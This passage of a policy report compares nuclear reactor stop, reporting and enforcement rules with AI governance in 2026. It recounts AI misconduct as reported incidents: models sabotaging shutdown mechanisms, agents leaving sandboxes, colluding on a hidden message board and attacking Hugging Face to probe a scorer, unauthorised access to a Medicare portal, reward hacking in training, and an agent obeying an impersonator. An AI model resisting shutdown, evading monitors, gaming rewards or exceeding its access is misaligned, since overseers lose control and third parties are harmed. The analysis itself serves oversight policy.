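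The NRC once allowed no departures from a licence. When it proposed an exception, it explained that compliance could prevent an operator from protecting the public, and that operators were understandably reluctant to break their licences. The exception, now 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets an operator depart from its specifications in an emergency, without asking the NRC first, when it must act immediately to protect public health and safety. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) makes this exception a condition of every power-reactor licence.

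Only a licensed senior operator or someone more senior may approve use of the exception, according to the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*. The parallel rule for newer plants in the Code of Federal Regulations applies only if no permitted action that would adequately protect people is immediately apparent, and saving money is not a ground for using it.

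Less urgent cases go to the regulator. According to the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants*, the agency may decline to enforce a specification when compliance would force an unnecessary shutdown with no benefit to health or safety.

The basic shutdown rules for some nuclear plants include an exception for cases where stopping could itself cause harm. An operator that exceeds a safety limit at a fuel reprocessing plant must take the corrective action in its specifications or shut down the affected process, unless doing so would further reduce the margin of safety. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical safety requirements* section, which covers uranium enrichment by gaseous diffusion, makes a similar exception where shutting down would increase the risk to the public or plant staff.

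### What counts as a safe state for an AI system

Reactor specifications name the end state a crew must reach, such as hot standby, but engineers still argue over which end state is best. In *TSTF Response to Letter from B. W. Miller (NRC)*, Schrader, Browning and colleagues defend an industry proposal to change some end states on the basis of risk. The coldest state is not necessarily the safest, because cooling a plant further takes time and makes it depend on different equipment.

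The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it "in a safe state". In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) points out that the Act doesn't define that state or explain how to reach it. A developer or regulator has at least five ways to stop or limit an AI system, and each needs its own definition.

| Action | Safe state | Harm the action can do or miss |
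|---|---|---|
| Hold a training run at a checkpoint | the developer has saved and secured the weights, and no agents are still running | thieves can still steal the weights; chips stand idle |
| Remove tools | agents can't act, and a person has finished or cancelled pending actions | a program may find another route; half-finished changes remain |
| Restrict features or users | the model answers only requests that the remaining safeguards cover | legitimate users lose access |
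| Roll back to an earlier version | a version with current test results runs under safeguards tested with it | the earlier version may contain the same fault, or one since repaired |
| Withdraw the model | nobody can use it, and services that need it run on a backup | services without a backup fail; published copies keep running |

Pausing a training run is the least disruptive kind of stop, because the developer can save the state and continue later. Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can be worse than letting it finish. If an agent is moving patient records between two hospital databases and loses access halfway, staff may not know which copy is current. A safe stop for that task might mean letting the agent finish the current record, then locking both databases until someone compares them.

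The effect of a shutdown also depends on where the operator intervenes. Perez lists six sites: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. If the developer stops the model from producing more output, the agent's program may still carry out earlier instructions. If a cloud company shuts down the program's server, someone can start the program elsewhere. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs investigators need. None of these measures can recall a message or reverse a completed payment, so Perez also proposes delaying some irreversible actions, for example by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable.

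A stop should not rely on the model's cooperation. Perez cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and others in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97 per cent of runs, even when told to allow the shutdown. The tests used older models in contrived situations, and in a more realistic benchmark models resisted shutdown in about 16 per cent of cases. A model acts through the program around it, so revoking that program's credentials or connections works whatever the model produces.

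Stop commands also need authentication. In another case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and that was enough for an agent to obey his orders to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges.

### Forty instruments and seven binding requirements

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the requirements in the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law apply to a system in operation. The others mostly require suspending a service or ending someone's right to use it.

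The proportion is low partly because of what Perez counted. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, and several others are voluntary by design. He also left out general laws that can apply to AI, such as vehicle codes. His stronger finding is that none of the forty fully sets out how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve and when operation may resume.

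Authority is unclear even under the binding laws. Under the EU AI Act, a company using a high-risk system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, but no public authority may operate the required stop function. In Korea, the head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, but the law names no lead agency. Vietnam's law comes closest to fully assigning authority. After a serious incident, developers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also require suspension.

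The few deadlines that exist are long. A Californian provider has 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. European authorities can give the operator of a non-compliant high-risk system up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw it. Those periods may suit a labelling fault or missing paperwork, but an AI agent that has exceeded a limit can take many more actions in 96 hours.

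Two American bills would fill some of the gaps, although neither has become law. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a defined incident. Companies would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the Secretary took up to five days to decide. The bill sets no conditions for a restart.

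Under California's PAUSE Act, a human moderator working for the chatbot company would permit the restart. If a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop responding until the moderator reviewed the exchange.

Perez proposes emergency orders that give reasons, state the conditions for resumption and name who may certify that the company has met them. Before deployment, everyone whose cooperation is needed for a stop would have to accept an interruption plan. The orders would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that they were necessary. This expiry reverses the reactor rule, under which a plant stays off until the regulator is satisfied.

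The better default depends on why the system stopped. A developer that crossed a published limit holds most of the evidence about the cause, so it should have to show that restarting is safe. If an official stopped the system at their own discretion, letting the order expire protects the developer from a stop that nobody ever has to justify. A law could use both defaults, one for each kind of stop.

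### Powers to stop inside a company

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing controls within AI companies. It uses public safety policies, risk reports and laws to describe a generic developer whose coding agents can change the developer's own software. It then applies safety engineering methods to examine who holds each power, what information that person receives and how the arrangement could fail.

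The published arrangements named nobody to hold four powers: pausing or restricting an agent or rerouting its work, maintaining access policies, assessing catastrophic risk, and reporting incidents. They also named someone who could temporarily expand deployment before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues caution that companies may have assigned these powers without saying so publicly. The pauses of 2026 show that somebody at the leading companies can stop work, but they don't show whether the engineer on duty at night can do so, as a reactor crew can.

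Slow monitoring can make a stop useless even if the right person has the authority to order it. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough given how fast agents act. In the typical system they describe, the monitor reviews a session after it ends, so its warning may arrive after a colleague has merged the agent's code. A stop can also come too late if the responsible person sees the danger but has to wait for the company's decision procedure.

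The team had no operating data, so this part of the analysis lists plausible failures rather than observed ones. OpenAI's newer system, described above, addresses some of the concern because it can pause a run automatically if staff do not acknowledge an urgent alert. For this to work, the required action has to be set in advance.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes such rules for single agents. Before an agent takes an important step, its software checks a set of mandatory conditions, each with its own responses. If a medication list is out of date, for example, the agent must fetch a new one before it can prepare an order. If a required human review misses its deadline, the software defers or stops the action and never approves it by default. A reviewer's approval lapses if anyone changes the model, the rules or the inputs before the action takes place. The same condition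 would suit a restart permit, so that a regulator's approval of a repaired model would not cover the next version.

In Zabolotnii's tests on constructed coding tasks, a rule that added up risk scores let through 56 of 63 faults it should have blocked, because good scores on some conditions offset a failure on another. Retuning the score with hindsight removed the difference between this rule and mandatory checks. On new cases written without knowledge of the rules, even the mandatory checks let through 35 of 79 faults, mostly because no check existed for them. A required action can't begin if nothing detects the condition that should trigger it, so any list of conditions also needs regular searches for missing ones.

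### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

One stop in 2026 came from the US government. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Perez explains that it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable 5, classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

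On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios report that Perez cites.

The government pointed to a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent process set by statute.

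To restore access, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the bypass, and the government validated it. Access then returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The sequence resembles the one that follows when a reactor exceeds a safety limit: shutdown, correction, evidence and permission. But there was no published limit for Anthropic to exceed, and it could not have known in advance what test it would have to pass before restarting. The order also fit the fault badly. A classifier bypass works for a user of any nationality, and the withdrawal cut off the defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws. An operating limit on known bypasses could have covered Fable 5 alone and stated how Anthropic had to demonstrate a repair.

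OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 that summer at the government's request, under protest. Perez notes that this delay rested on voluntary agreements.

### The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI itself decided on each of its pauses between July and September. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks. *Path to Astra* records that the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI did not need a regulator's approval to restart the run.

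The pause of 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, was more limited. Perez reports that the company moved Astra to isolated test environments with restricted network and tool access, and that development continued. This was closer to a remedial action under an LCO than to a shutdown, since work could resume once it met stricter security controls. If a model actually reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

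In September, after a model in training reached the live internet, OpenAI stopped the affected run and announced a pause in other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The company therefore decides both what went wrong and whether it has been fixed, and it has published no test for either. In November it arranged for METR to study its largest reinforcement learning run, which suggests that such training had resumed or soon would. The arrangement does not show when the pause ended or on what evidence.

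Anthropic also paused on its own authority. In an August post, it disclosed that it had rolled back training of Mythos Preview in February, after finding that the model was gaining reward by exploiting flaws in its tasks, and had frozen its reinforcement learning environments in April. Perez notes that Anthropic announced neither step at the time. In the same post, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

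Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped valuable work without an order, so companies do sometimes pause voluntarily. But the company also decides when a voluntary pause ends. The February and April stops were secret while they lasted, so outsiders could not check the repairs before Anthropic resumed. Anthropic's policy commits it to delay development as needed in two of the three competitive situations it considers, and Perez finds nothing in the policy about stopping a model already running.

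### An illustrative specification for a training run

A regulator could derive some AI completion times from the number of agents at work. If each unmonitored agent had a 0.1 per cent chance per hour of a seriously unwanted action, the invented rate used earlier, about ten agent-hours would bring the chance of at least one such action to 1 per cent. With n agents, the time allowed would be roughly

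10 / n hours.

A limit of ten unmonitored agent-hours would let ten agents run for an hour, but a thousand for only 36 seconds. A person can't respond that quickly, so the stop has to be automatic. OpenAI's stated time for cutting off a job, 35 seconds, would just meet the 36-second limit.

The table applies the reactor pattern to a reinforcement learning run with 1,000 agents, using illustrative values. An agent leaving its sandbox counts as exceeding the safety limit, and the last row copies LCO 3.0.3. The training team can't authorise its own restart in any row, and each permission covers only the model and safeguards that the reviewer examined.

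| Condition | Required action | Completion time | Authority to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitoring stage fails but the others work | halve the number of agents, then repair the stage | 1 hour to halve; 24 hours to repair, or hold the run at a checkpoint | safety officer on duty, after testing the repair |
| All monitoring fails | cut off model output to every agent automatically | 35 seconds | safety officer on duty, after testing the repair |
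| Measured ability falls outside the forecast in the safety case | reassess the case and set restrictions | 7 days, or hold the run within 6 more hours | reviewers outside the training team |
| An agent leaves its sandbox | cut off the job and its credentials; preserve weights and logs; hold every run with the same flaw | 35 seconds for the job; 1 hour for the other runs | regulator |
| No listed action fits, or staff miss a deadline that has no further action | hold the run at a checkpoint | 1 hour | head of safety, after notifying the regulator |

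## Recording and reporting violations

A regulator that has to approve a restart needs to know what went wrong, and it usually learns this from the operator. American reactor operators must telephone the NRC within hours of certain events and send a written report within two months. They also keep an internal record of the many smaller faults they don't report individually. AI laws have begun to require reports too, but mostly of events that have already caused serious harm.

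### The telephone call and the written report

*§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the US government's continuously updated text of its regulations (eCFR), requires notification by telephone, with a deadline that depends on the event.

| Deadline | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | the operator declares an emergency, or departs from its specifications to protect the public |
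| 4 hours | the crew starts a shutdown that the specifications require; the protection system trips a running reactor |
| 8 hours | a barrier is seriously degraded; a fault could have stopped a safety system from doing its job |

During the event, the operator must also report any worsening of plant conditions, whether its countermeasures are working, and any plant behaviour it does not understand. The NRC can require it to keep a communication line to the agency open.

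The written account is called a Licensee Event Report. eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* requires the operator to send it within 60 days of discovering the event, and to report events up to three years old. Reportable events include shutdowns completed because the specifications required them, emergency departures from the specifications, and nearly any operation that the specifications prohibit. These must be reported even if nobody was hurt and no radioactive material escaped.

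When the cooling pump fails at full power, the operator's duty to report to the NRC depends on what happens next. If staff repair the pump at hour 50, they have met the required action in time, and the operator normally doesn't have to call or file a report. If the repair time runs out and the crew begins to shut down at hour 72, the operator must call the NRC by hour 76 and file a written report once the shutdown is complete. If the crew misses the shutdown deadlines and keeps the reactor running, the operator must report that too, even if the pump was never needed.

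The rule treats shared causes more strictly than single faults. An operator need not report one failed component as a lost safety function if backup equipment in the same system could have performed that function. But if one cause disables two independent channels of a shutdown system, the operator must report it. The operator also need not report a late test if the equipment then passes.

The report has to be clear to a reader who knows commercial reactors but is unfamiliar with this one. It describes the plant's condition before the event, the sequence and times of what happened, the cause of each failure if known, how staff discovered it, and the make and model of each failed component. The operator also assesses the safety consequences, describes its corrective actions and refers to similar events at the plant.

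The NRC publishes Licensee Event Reports, and other operators use them. In a notice on whether to drop the telephone calls for non-emergency events, the Federal Register (2021) reports that commenters agreed the change would not harm their organisations. Several industry commenters named Licensee Event Reports among their main sources of operating experience. The industry has an interest in reducing its reporting duties, but the distinction between calls and reports is plausible, because a call helps the regulator respond, while other plants learn more from a full report.

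These rules may soon change. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports that the NRC wants to revise the reporting of non-emergency events and reduce routine reporting and record-keeping. The final rule is planned for 31 March 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026).

### The corrective action programme

The plant still keeps an internal record of the repaired pump. The NRC's quality assurance rules, in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, require operators to identify and correct faults promptly. If a fault is significant, the operator must also find its cause, act to prevent a repeat and inform management. Operators do this through a corrective action programme.

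Typically, any worker can file a condition report. Shift staff check whether the equipment still counts as operable and whether the operator must notify the NRC. A screening group then grades the problem to determine how deeply to investigate it, and assigns each action to a named person with a due date. After a serious problem, staff later check that the correction worked. A plant can file thousands of these reports a year, most of them about minor faults.

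The programme depends on the operator's candour, so NRC inspectors review how well the plant finds and resolves its own problems.

Under eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, a nuclear power plant operator must keep the records behind a Licensee Event Report for three years after issuing the report. Operators of research and test reactors must keep their reviews of exceeded limits until the NRC terminates the licence. A power plant's published report lasts longer than its supporting records, which is a reason to include the evidence in the report.

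### What AI developers must report

The table compares the reactor rule with the main duties on developers of frontier AI. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rule | What to report | To whom | Deadline | Public? | Limit broken but no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor rules | prohibited operation, required shutdowns, lost safety functions and other listed events | NRC | 1, 4 or 8 hours by telephone for some events; 60 days in writing | yes | reportable if the specifications prohibited the operation |
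| California SB 53, in force | critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | no; yearly summary from 2027 | only for certain kinds of deception by a model |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | critical safety incidents | a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | yearly report on AI safety | close to California's rule |
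| EU AI Act, in force | serious incidents | the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | without undue delay | no | generally not |
| EU code of practice | serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | as above | first report in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | no | a serious security breach may count; most others do not |

California's 15-day and 24-hour deadlines appear in the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from tampering with or theft of a model's weights and the other from loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis for the California Legislature describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth requires no harm. It covers a model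 that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

If all of a California developer's monitoring failed for an hour while a thousand agents were working, and nothing bad happened, the developer would normally not have to report it. A nuclear reactor operator would have to telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within eight hours if the reactor lost a whole safety function for an hour.

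New York came closer to the reactor rule before it amended its law. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 counted a critical failure of technical or administrative controls as a safety incident if the failure provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amendment, which AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* dates to 27 March 2026, brought the act closer to California's approach and moved enforcement to 2027. Illinois has also taken up frontier AI in SB 315, so developers may have to follow several state definitions and deadlines for the same event.

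New York's deadline is still much shorter than California's. According to the act's sponsor in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, developers must report when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If the deadline ran only from a firm conclusion, a company could delay reporting by leaving its investigation open.

### How the account of the Hugging Face incident changed

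Hugging Face detected and stopped the July 2026 intrusion without knowing where it came from. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. OpenAI gave its first public account on 21 July, describing a single system that had strayed while pursuing the goal of its evaluation.

Fuller accounts appeared on 26 August in a technical report from OpenAI and an independent investigation by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. According to Perez, these reports described about 1,200 agents, rather than a single system, that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators also revised the account of the attack's purpose, which now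 seemed to be mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

These corrections change what the developer has to repair. Under the first account, it needs a stronger barrier around one system. Under the later one, it also needs to block communication between agents, monitor them as a group and fix a scorer that attracted so much effort. If the developer had closed the case in July, those faults would have remained.

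The full reports came 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents, well within the 60 days a reactor operator has. But no reporting deadline required OpenAI to publish them, and METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI let them. An event-reporting rule should therefore require a quick first notice, labelled as provisional, and a later report that corrects it. The EU code does this, and asks for updates at least every four weeks while an incident continues and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

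It is unclear whether California's law required a report of the incident. Nobody died or was injured, so the incident would probably have to qualify as deception by a model. The law makes an exception for tests of deception, but this evaluation was designed to measure cyber skills, so the exception may not apply. The state would still have to decide whether the agents' conduct showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A rule based on operating limits would be simpler to apply, because it would depend on whether the agents left the environment they were supposed to stay in.

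### The 84 days before Australia heard of the Medicare access

Another case in 2026 involved access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place on 18 June, and OpenAI reported it to the Australian government 84 days later, on 10 September. OpenAI says it learned of the access only in August.

If that is right, the company took 44 to 74 days to find out, depending on the date in August, and then another 10 to 40 days to inform the government. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, and a reporting deadline would shorten the second.

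A 60-day limit like the reactor rule's, counted from discovery, would have allowed the whole second delay. OpenAI would have met California's 15-day limit only if it had learned of the access on or after 26 August. It would have missed New York's 72-hour limit if it had learned of the access at any time in August. These comparisons only illustrate the deadlines, since none of the three rules governed a report to Australia.

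A reporting deadline that starts at discovery is fair to companies that report promptly, but it also benefits companies that look less carefully for violations. The record should therefore include the dates of both the violation and its discovery. A developer that regularly takes two months to notice that its agents have entered other people's systems is failing to monitor them adequately, even if it then reports quickly.

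The case also raises the question of who should be told first. A California report goes to a state office, but the owner of the affected system may be on another continent. Data-protection law may require a separate notice, but a frontier AI rule could require developers to warn the owner and the regulator at the same time.

### Breaches of a company's own policy

Most limits on AI development are in company policies, so the company often has the only record of a breach. When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had fallen short of the first version in several ways. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late. In some tests, it had not used standard techniques that might have slightly improved the model's performance. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

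Under the reactor rule, an operator would not need to report the late tests if the equipment then passed. The weaker testing matters more because, like an instrument that reads low, it could make a dangerous ability look smaller than it was. The developer would have to repeat the tests properly to know whether the model had been below the threshold.

The 2024 policy also set up something like a small corrective action programme. Staff could anonymously report suspected non-compliance to the officer responsible for the policy. The company promised to investigate reports, document corrective action and tell its board about substantial cases and overall trends. It did not commit to publishing each case or to a common format, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a short list of breaches reflected good compliance or a limited search for them.

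Violation records should include disputed cases and the reasons for each decision, because a developer that reads an ambiguous rule in its own favour will not record a violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI denied a breach and said the relevant wording was ambiguous.

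### What an AI event record needs

The RAISE Act requires little detail in an incident report. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists four required items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement of the event, and whether it involved internal use. This is enough to alert an official, but not enough for an engineer at another company to learn how to prevent the same failure.

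The contents of a Licensee Event Report suggest what to add.

| In a reactor report | In an AI event record |
|---|---|
| plant conditions before the event | model version, stage of development, tools, permissions and number of agents |
| equipment already out of service | safeguards that were switched off, weakened or broken |
| dates and times | when the system crossed the limit, when an alarm sounded, when a person understood it, when the activity stopped and when the company reported it |
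| cause and failure mode | what the model did, which controls failed, and what remains unknown |
| method of discovery | a monitor, an employee, a user or the victim |
| other equipment that could have done the job | safeguards that would have held if the event had gone further |
| corrective action and similar events | what the developer changed, how it tested the change, and earlier cases |

A record of an AI violation should state the limit, the measured value and how long the system was outside the limit, so that readers can compare it with other cases. For example, a record could state that 40 agents had write access to a database for three hours when the limit allowed only read access, rather than that "the agent exceeded its permissions."

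The AI industry also needs common terms. Reactor operators identify failed components with codes from a published standard, so a reader can find every report about the same kind of valve. AI developers do not yet agree on what counts as a loss of control. Stix and colleagues warn that vague definitions could cause false alarms and missed early warnings. They sort events by how severe the events are and how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain, while "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain.

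A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control much more broadly, to include any system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. A reporting rule with that definition would cover most violations of operating limits, whether or not they caused harm. It could also send the regulator too many trivial cases, such as an agent editing the wrong file. Reactor operators avoid this problem by recording small faults in the corrective action programme, where inspectors can read them, and reporting only listed events to the NRC.

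Investigators need the original evidence as well as the report. For AI, this includes logs of what agents did, their written reasoning, the safeguard settings and the model's weights. Keeping the weights lets investigators rerun the same model under the same conditions. The EU code asks developers to keep incident documentation for at least five years, longer than the three years for a power reactor's event records. A long period is better because a later incident may show that an old one was more serious than anyone thought.

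### Confidentiality, security and fear of liability

A report that explains how agents escaped a sandbox could help somebody repeat the attack. It might also expose personal data, trade secrets or the location of model weights. California therefore requires its Office of Emergency Services to restrict reports on the internal use of frontier models to staff with a specific need to know. The office must also report to the legislature each year on the incidents it reviewed, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* sets the first due date as 1 January 2027. An annual summary may reveal a trend, but it comes too late to warn a company that already has the same fault.

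The sponsor of New York's law says it gives wider access to incident reports than California's does. Both states accept reports from the public as well as from developers. Outside reports are a useful check because a developer may notice an intrusion only after others do, as OpenAI's four-day search after Hugging Face's disclosure suggests.

The nuclear system publishes most event reports but withholds sensitive details about plant security. AI regulators could do something similar. Regulators and independent investigators would receive the full report, other developers would quickly get a warning with enough detail to check their own systems, and the public would learn which limit was violated, the consequences and the corrective action. Any decision to withhold technical details should have a review date, since there is much less reason for secrecy once everyone has fixed the flaw.

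Fear of liability is harder to deal with. A frank report may be the best evidence against the company that wrote it, so the company's lawyers will want fewer facts and softer language. According to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), New York's law lets reporting companies distinguish what they controlled from what third parties controlled. This should make them less reluctant to report an event whose causes are still uncertain, but it could also encourage them to blame suppliers and customers.

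Aviation offers stronger protection. In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though accidents and crimes are excluded. Employees of AI developers could use a similar channel to report near misses. Extending the same immunity to a developer would be riskier, because the developer could avoid a penalty for a breach that it had every reason to foresee. It would be better to treat developers leniently when they report minor breaches promptly and completely, hold them fully liable for harm to others, and penalise concealment.

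## What makes a limit binding: licences, graded findings and penalties

A report to a regulator has little effect unless the regulator can act on it. In the United States, nobody may run a power reactor without an NRC licence, and the technical specifications are conditions of that licence. An operator that breaks them risks losing the licence, which is worth far more than any fine.

### What an operator loses when the NRC stops a plant

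The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) describes notices of violation and civil penalties as the NRC's main enforcement tools. The agency can also modify, suspend or revoke a licence by order, and bar individuals from the industry, sometimes permanently.

In March 1987, the NRC ordered the two working reactors at Peach Bottom to shut down because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty, although no temperature or pressure had passed its limit. Unit 2 stayed off for about two years, until the NRC allowed it to restart. The agency also proposed a $1.25 million fine.

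A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth $960,000 at an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour. Two years offline would cost the owner about $700 million in sales, or 560 times that fine. Inflation adjustments have more than tripled the statutory maximum from $100,000 per violation per day, but it is still well below the value of a day's electricity.

### Severity levels and colours

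Traditional enforcement is one of the two ways the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades breaches. Staff give each violation a severity level from I, the most serious, to IV, and consider what it could have caused as well as what it did cause. According to Morgan Lewis, the NRC generally handles a Level IV violation without a formal citation, while Levels I to III go to escalated enforcement and may bring a fine. The NRC's enforcement policy has traditionally listed exceeding a safety limit as an example of a Level I violation. The latest version of the policy, published in *Revision of the NRC Enforcement Policy* (2026), took effect on 27 February.

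The NRC instead grades most inspection findings at working reactors by colour. Analysts estimate how much the fault increased the yearly frequency of core damage, an accident in which the fuel overheats and breaks down.

| Colour | Added core-damage frequency per year | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | below 10^-6 | the operator corrects the fault; routine inspection continues |
| White | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | inspectors return to check the cause and the correction |
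| Yellow | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | a broader inspection looks for related weaknesses |
| Red | above 10^-4 | a large team examines the whole plant, and senior NRC managers become involved |

Findings also accumulate, so several White findings can bring the same oversight as one Yellow finding. If the NRC concludes that a plant's overall performance is unacceptable, it keeps the plant shut.

Suppose inspectors discover that a cooling pump could not have started for 90 days because staff had fitted the wrong part. With the pump unavailable, the plant's risk model gives a core-damage frequency 2×10^-5 a year higher than normal. Both figures are invented. The finding scores

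2×10^-5 × 90 / 365 ≈ 4.9×10^-6,

which is White. If staff had noticed after 72 hours, the score would have been 1.6×10^-7, well inside Green. After half a year it would have reached Yellow. The same broken pump can therefore lead to three levels of oversight, depending mainly on how long nobody noticed it. The operator can dispute a proposed colour at a regulatory conference, for which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Enforcement Policy* provides.

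A coloured finding normally leads to more inspection but no fine. The NRC uses severity levels and fines mainly for wilful violations, conduct that obstructs its oversight and breaches with actual consequences. An operator that had known about the pump and hidden it would face both a coloured finding and the system of severity levels and fines.

An AI regulator could not yet calculate such a colour rating, because nobody has an accident model that estimates how much a breach increases the frequency of accidents. It could still announce in advance how oversight will increase after each kind of breach, and keep its heaviest fines for concealment and real harm.

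### Five sources of force for an AI limit

| Source | Who can change the limit | What can follow a breach | Power to compel a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | the company | criticism; legal action if its statements misled people | the company's own managers |
| Voluntary accord | the signatories | loss of reputation | none |
| Statute | the legislature | fines and court orders | only if the statute grants it |
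| Licence | the regulator, usually at the operator's request | closer inspection, fines, suspension | the regulator |
| Treaty | the member states | action by other states | usually depends on national law |

Anthropic's pause pledge shows how weak the first of these can be. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing training if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional pledge, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that pausing on its own would do little good if less careful developers continued.

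That argument is reasonable, and it would apply to almost any company acting alone. But it means the limit lapsed as competition made it harder to keep. A reactor operator that found its pressure limit commercially inconvenient would have to apply to the NRC for a licence amendment and justify the new value. California's SB 53 does not prevent such a lapse. It obliges a large developer to follow its published framework, but the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

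The White House accord of 29 September 2026 put similar promises into a joint document. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a "statement of principles" on robust internal controls. The companies also agreed to external auditors and board committees. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it, and it sets no threshold at which anyone must stop.

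Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed in June, also relies on cooperation. It provides for developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models, though Congress could still create a licence by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that the order is mostly about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and that it continues a shift away from the safety concerns of Executive Order 14110, which had already been revoked.

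The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's actions since April nevertheless amount to a licensing regime. Ten days after the order, for example, the Commerce Department issued the directive that took two Anthropic models offline. If so, developers have the burden of a licence without its main benefit, which is being able to read the conditions in advance.

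Courts can also give voluntary standards some force. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American judges assess negligence by what was reasonable, even if a whole industry does less. In 1932, a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A victim of an AI accident could similarly argue that a developer should have followed a well-known safety framework.

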